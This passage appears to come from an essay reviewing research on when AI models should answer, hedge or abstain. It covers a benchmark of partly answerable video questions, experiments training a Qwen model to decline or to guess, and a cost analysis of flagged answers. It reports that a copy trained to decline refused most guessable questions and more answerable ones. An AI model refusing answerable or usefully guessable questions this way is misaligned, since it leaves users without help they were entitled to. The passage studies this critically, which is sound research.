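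The approach also requires the model to have some knowledge of the subject. On questions about housing law, which Qwen often got wrong from memory, the system scored 2.0 and the ordinary system scored 11.4. If a question were about a company's unpublished sales figures, the model would have no knowledge to compare with the report.

### Guessing from incomplete evidence

A similar question is how a model should respond to incomplete evidence, which often lets it narrow the answer but not settle it. Zhang and colleagues count a hedged guess as the right response in such cases. In one of their videos, a worker scrapes a patch of floor beside a finished section, which suggests what work comes next.

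The ClueProbe benchmark has 661 answerable, 429 guessable and 631 unanswerable questions. Under an ordinary prompt, the ten models gave definite answers to at least 92.8% of the guessable questions. These answers usually fit the visible clues (76.8% on average, compared with 47.6% without the video), but the models were wrong to present them as fact. No model gave a suitably hedged guess more than 3.3% of the time.

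When a second prompt let models choose between answering, guessing and declining, most declined more often instead of guessing. GPT-6.1 Terra did best, making suitable guesses on 49.8% of the guessable questions.

The researchers then trained two copies of Qwen3-VL-8B on the same 546 questions. The training differed only on the 147 guessable questions, where one copy learned to decline and the other learned to guess and name the clue. The table shows results under the second prompt.

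| | Before training | Trained to decline | Trained to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessable: suitable guess | 1.6% | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| Guessable: declined | 51.3% | 91.6% | 30.8% |
| Answerable: correct | 89.3% | 79.9% | 84.4% |
| Answerable: declined | 2.7% | 15.7% | 2.1% |
| Unanswerable: declined | 86.8% | 99.2% | 87.3% |

The copy trained to decline would have by far the highest abstention recall on a test that labeled the guessable questions unanswerable. But it is arguably the worst of the three for a user, because it discards nearly all the partial evidence and declines more questions that the video answers. Training to guess had a smaller drawback. That copy sometimes hedged when the answer was plainly visible, which explains why it lost accuracy on answerable questions.

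### The costs of silence and of warnings

A silent wrong answer misleads the user, while a warning takes time to read and check. Chow's rule compares answering with abstaining, and it can be extended to include a flagged answer. Suppose that a silent wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs 0.2. A flagged wrong answer costs 0.4, because some readers will check it, and every flag costs 0.02 in attention. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, the average costs are:

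silent answer = 1 − *p*

flagged answer = 0.4 × (1 − *p*) + 0.02

| Probability of being right | Silent answer | Flagged answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | **0.01** | 0.024 | 0.20 |
| 91% | 0.09 | **0.056** | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.22 | **0.20** |

With these invented penalties, the model should answer without a flag when its answer is more than about 97% likely to be right, flag its answer between 55% and 97%, and abstain below 55%. The middle row is the earlier example, in which a table is right 99% of the time and a contradictory note is right 90% of the time. The best response there is a flagged answer, which MM-AQA would count as a failure.

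The right thresholds depend on how much a warning reduces the harm of a wrong answer and how much attention it takes. None of these studies measured either. The two are probably connected, because readers who see many false alarms may stop checking, and a flagged error would then do nearly as much harm as an unflagged one. Pham Van and Tran point out that they measured what the answers in their study contain, not whether people act on it.

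Researchers could learn a lot without a user study by recording whether a model abstained, chose a side without mentioning the conflict, chose a side and flagged the conflict, or reported both sides. They could separately record whether any figure it chose was right. Recoding Sonnet's 53 answers to MM-AQA's contradictory notes this way would show how many followed the document and how many mentioned the note. Researchers should also pair each conflicting document with an intact version to measure false alarms. To test whether a model weighs its sources, they could keep the two figures the same and change only their sources, for example by moving the conflicting figure from an unsigned note to an audited correction.

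Measuring the effect on users requires an experiment with human participants. They could make decisions from documents, some with known errors, with each person assigned one style of AI response and the share of false warnings varied. The experiment would count the wrong decisions people make when the AI doesn't mention errors, and measure how much time warnings add when a document has none.
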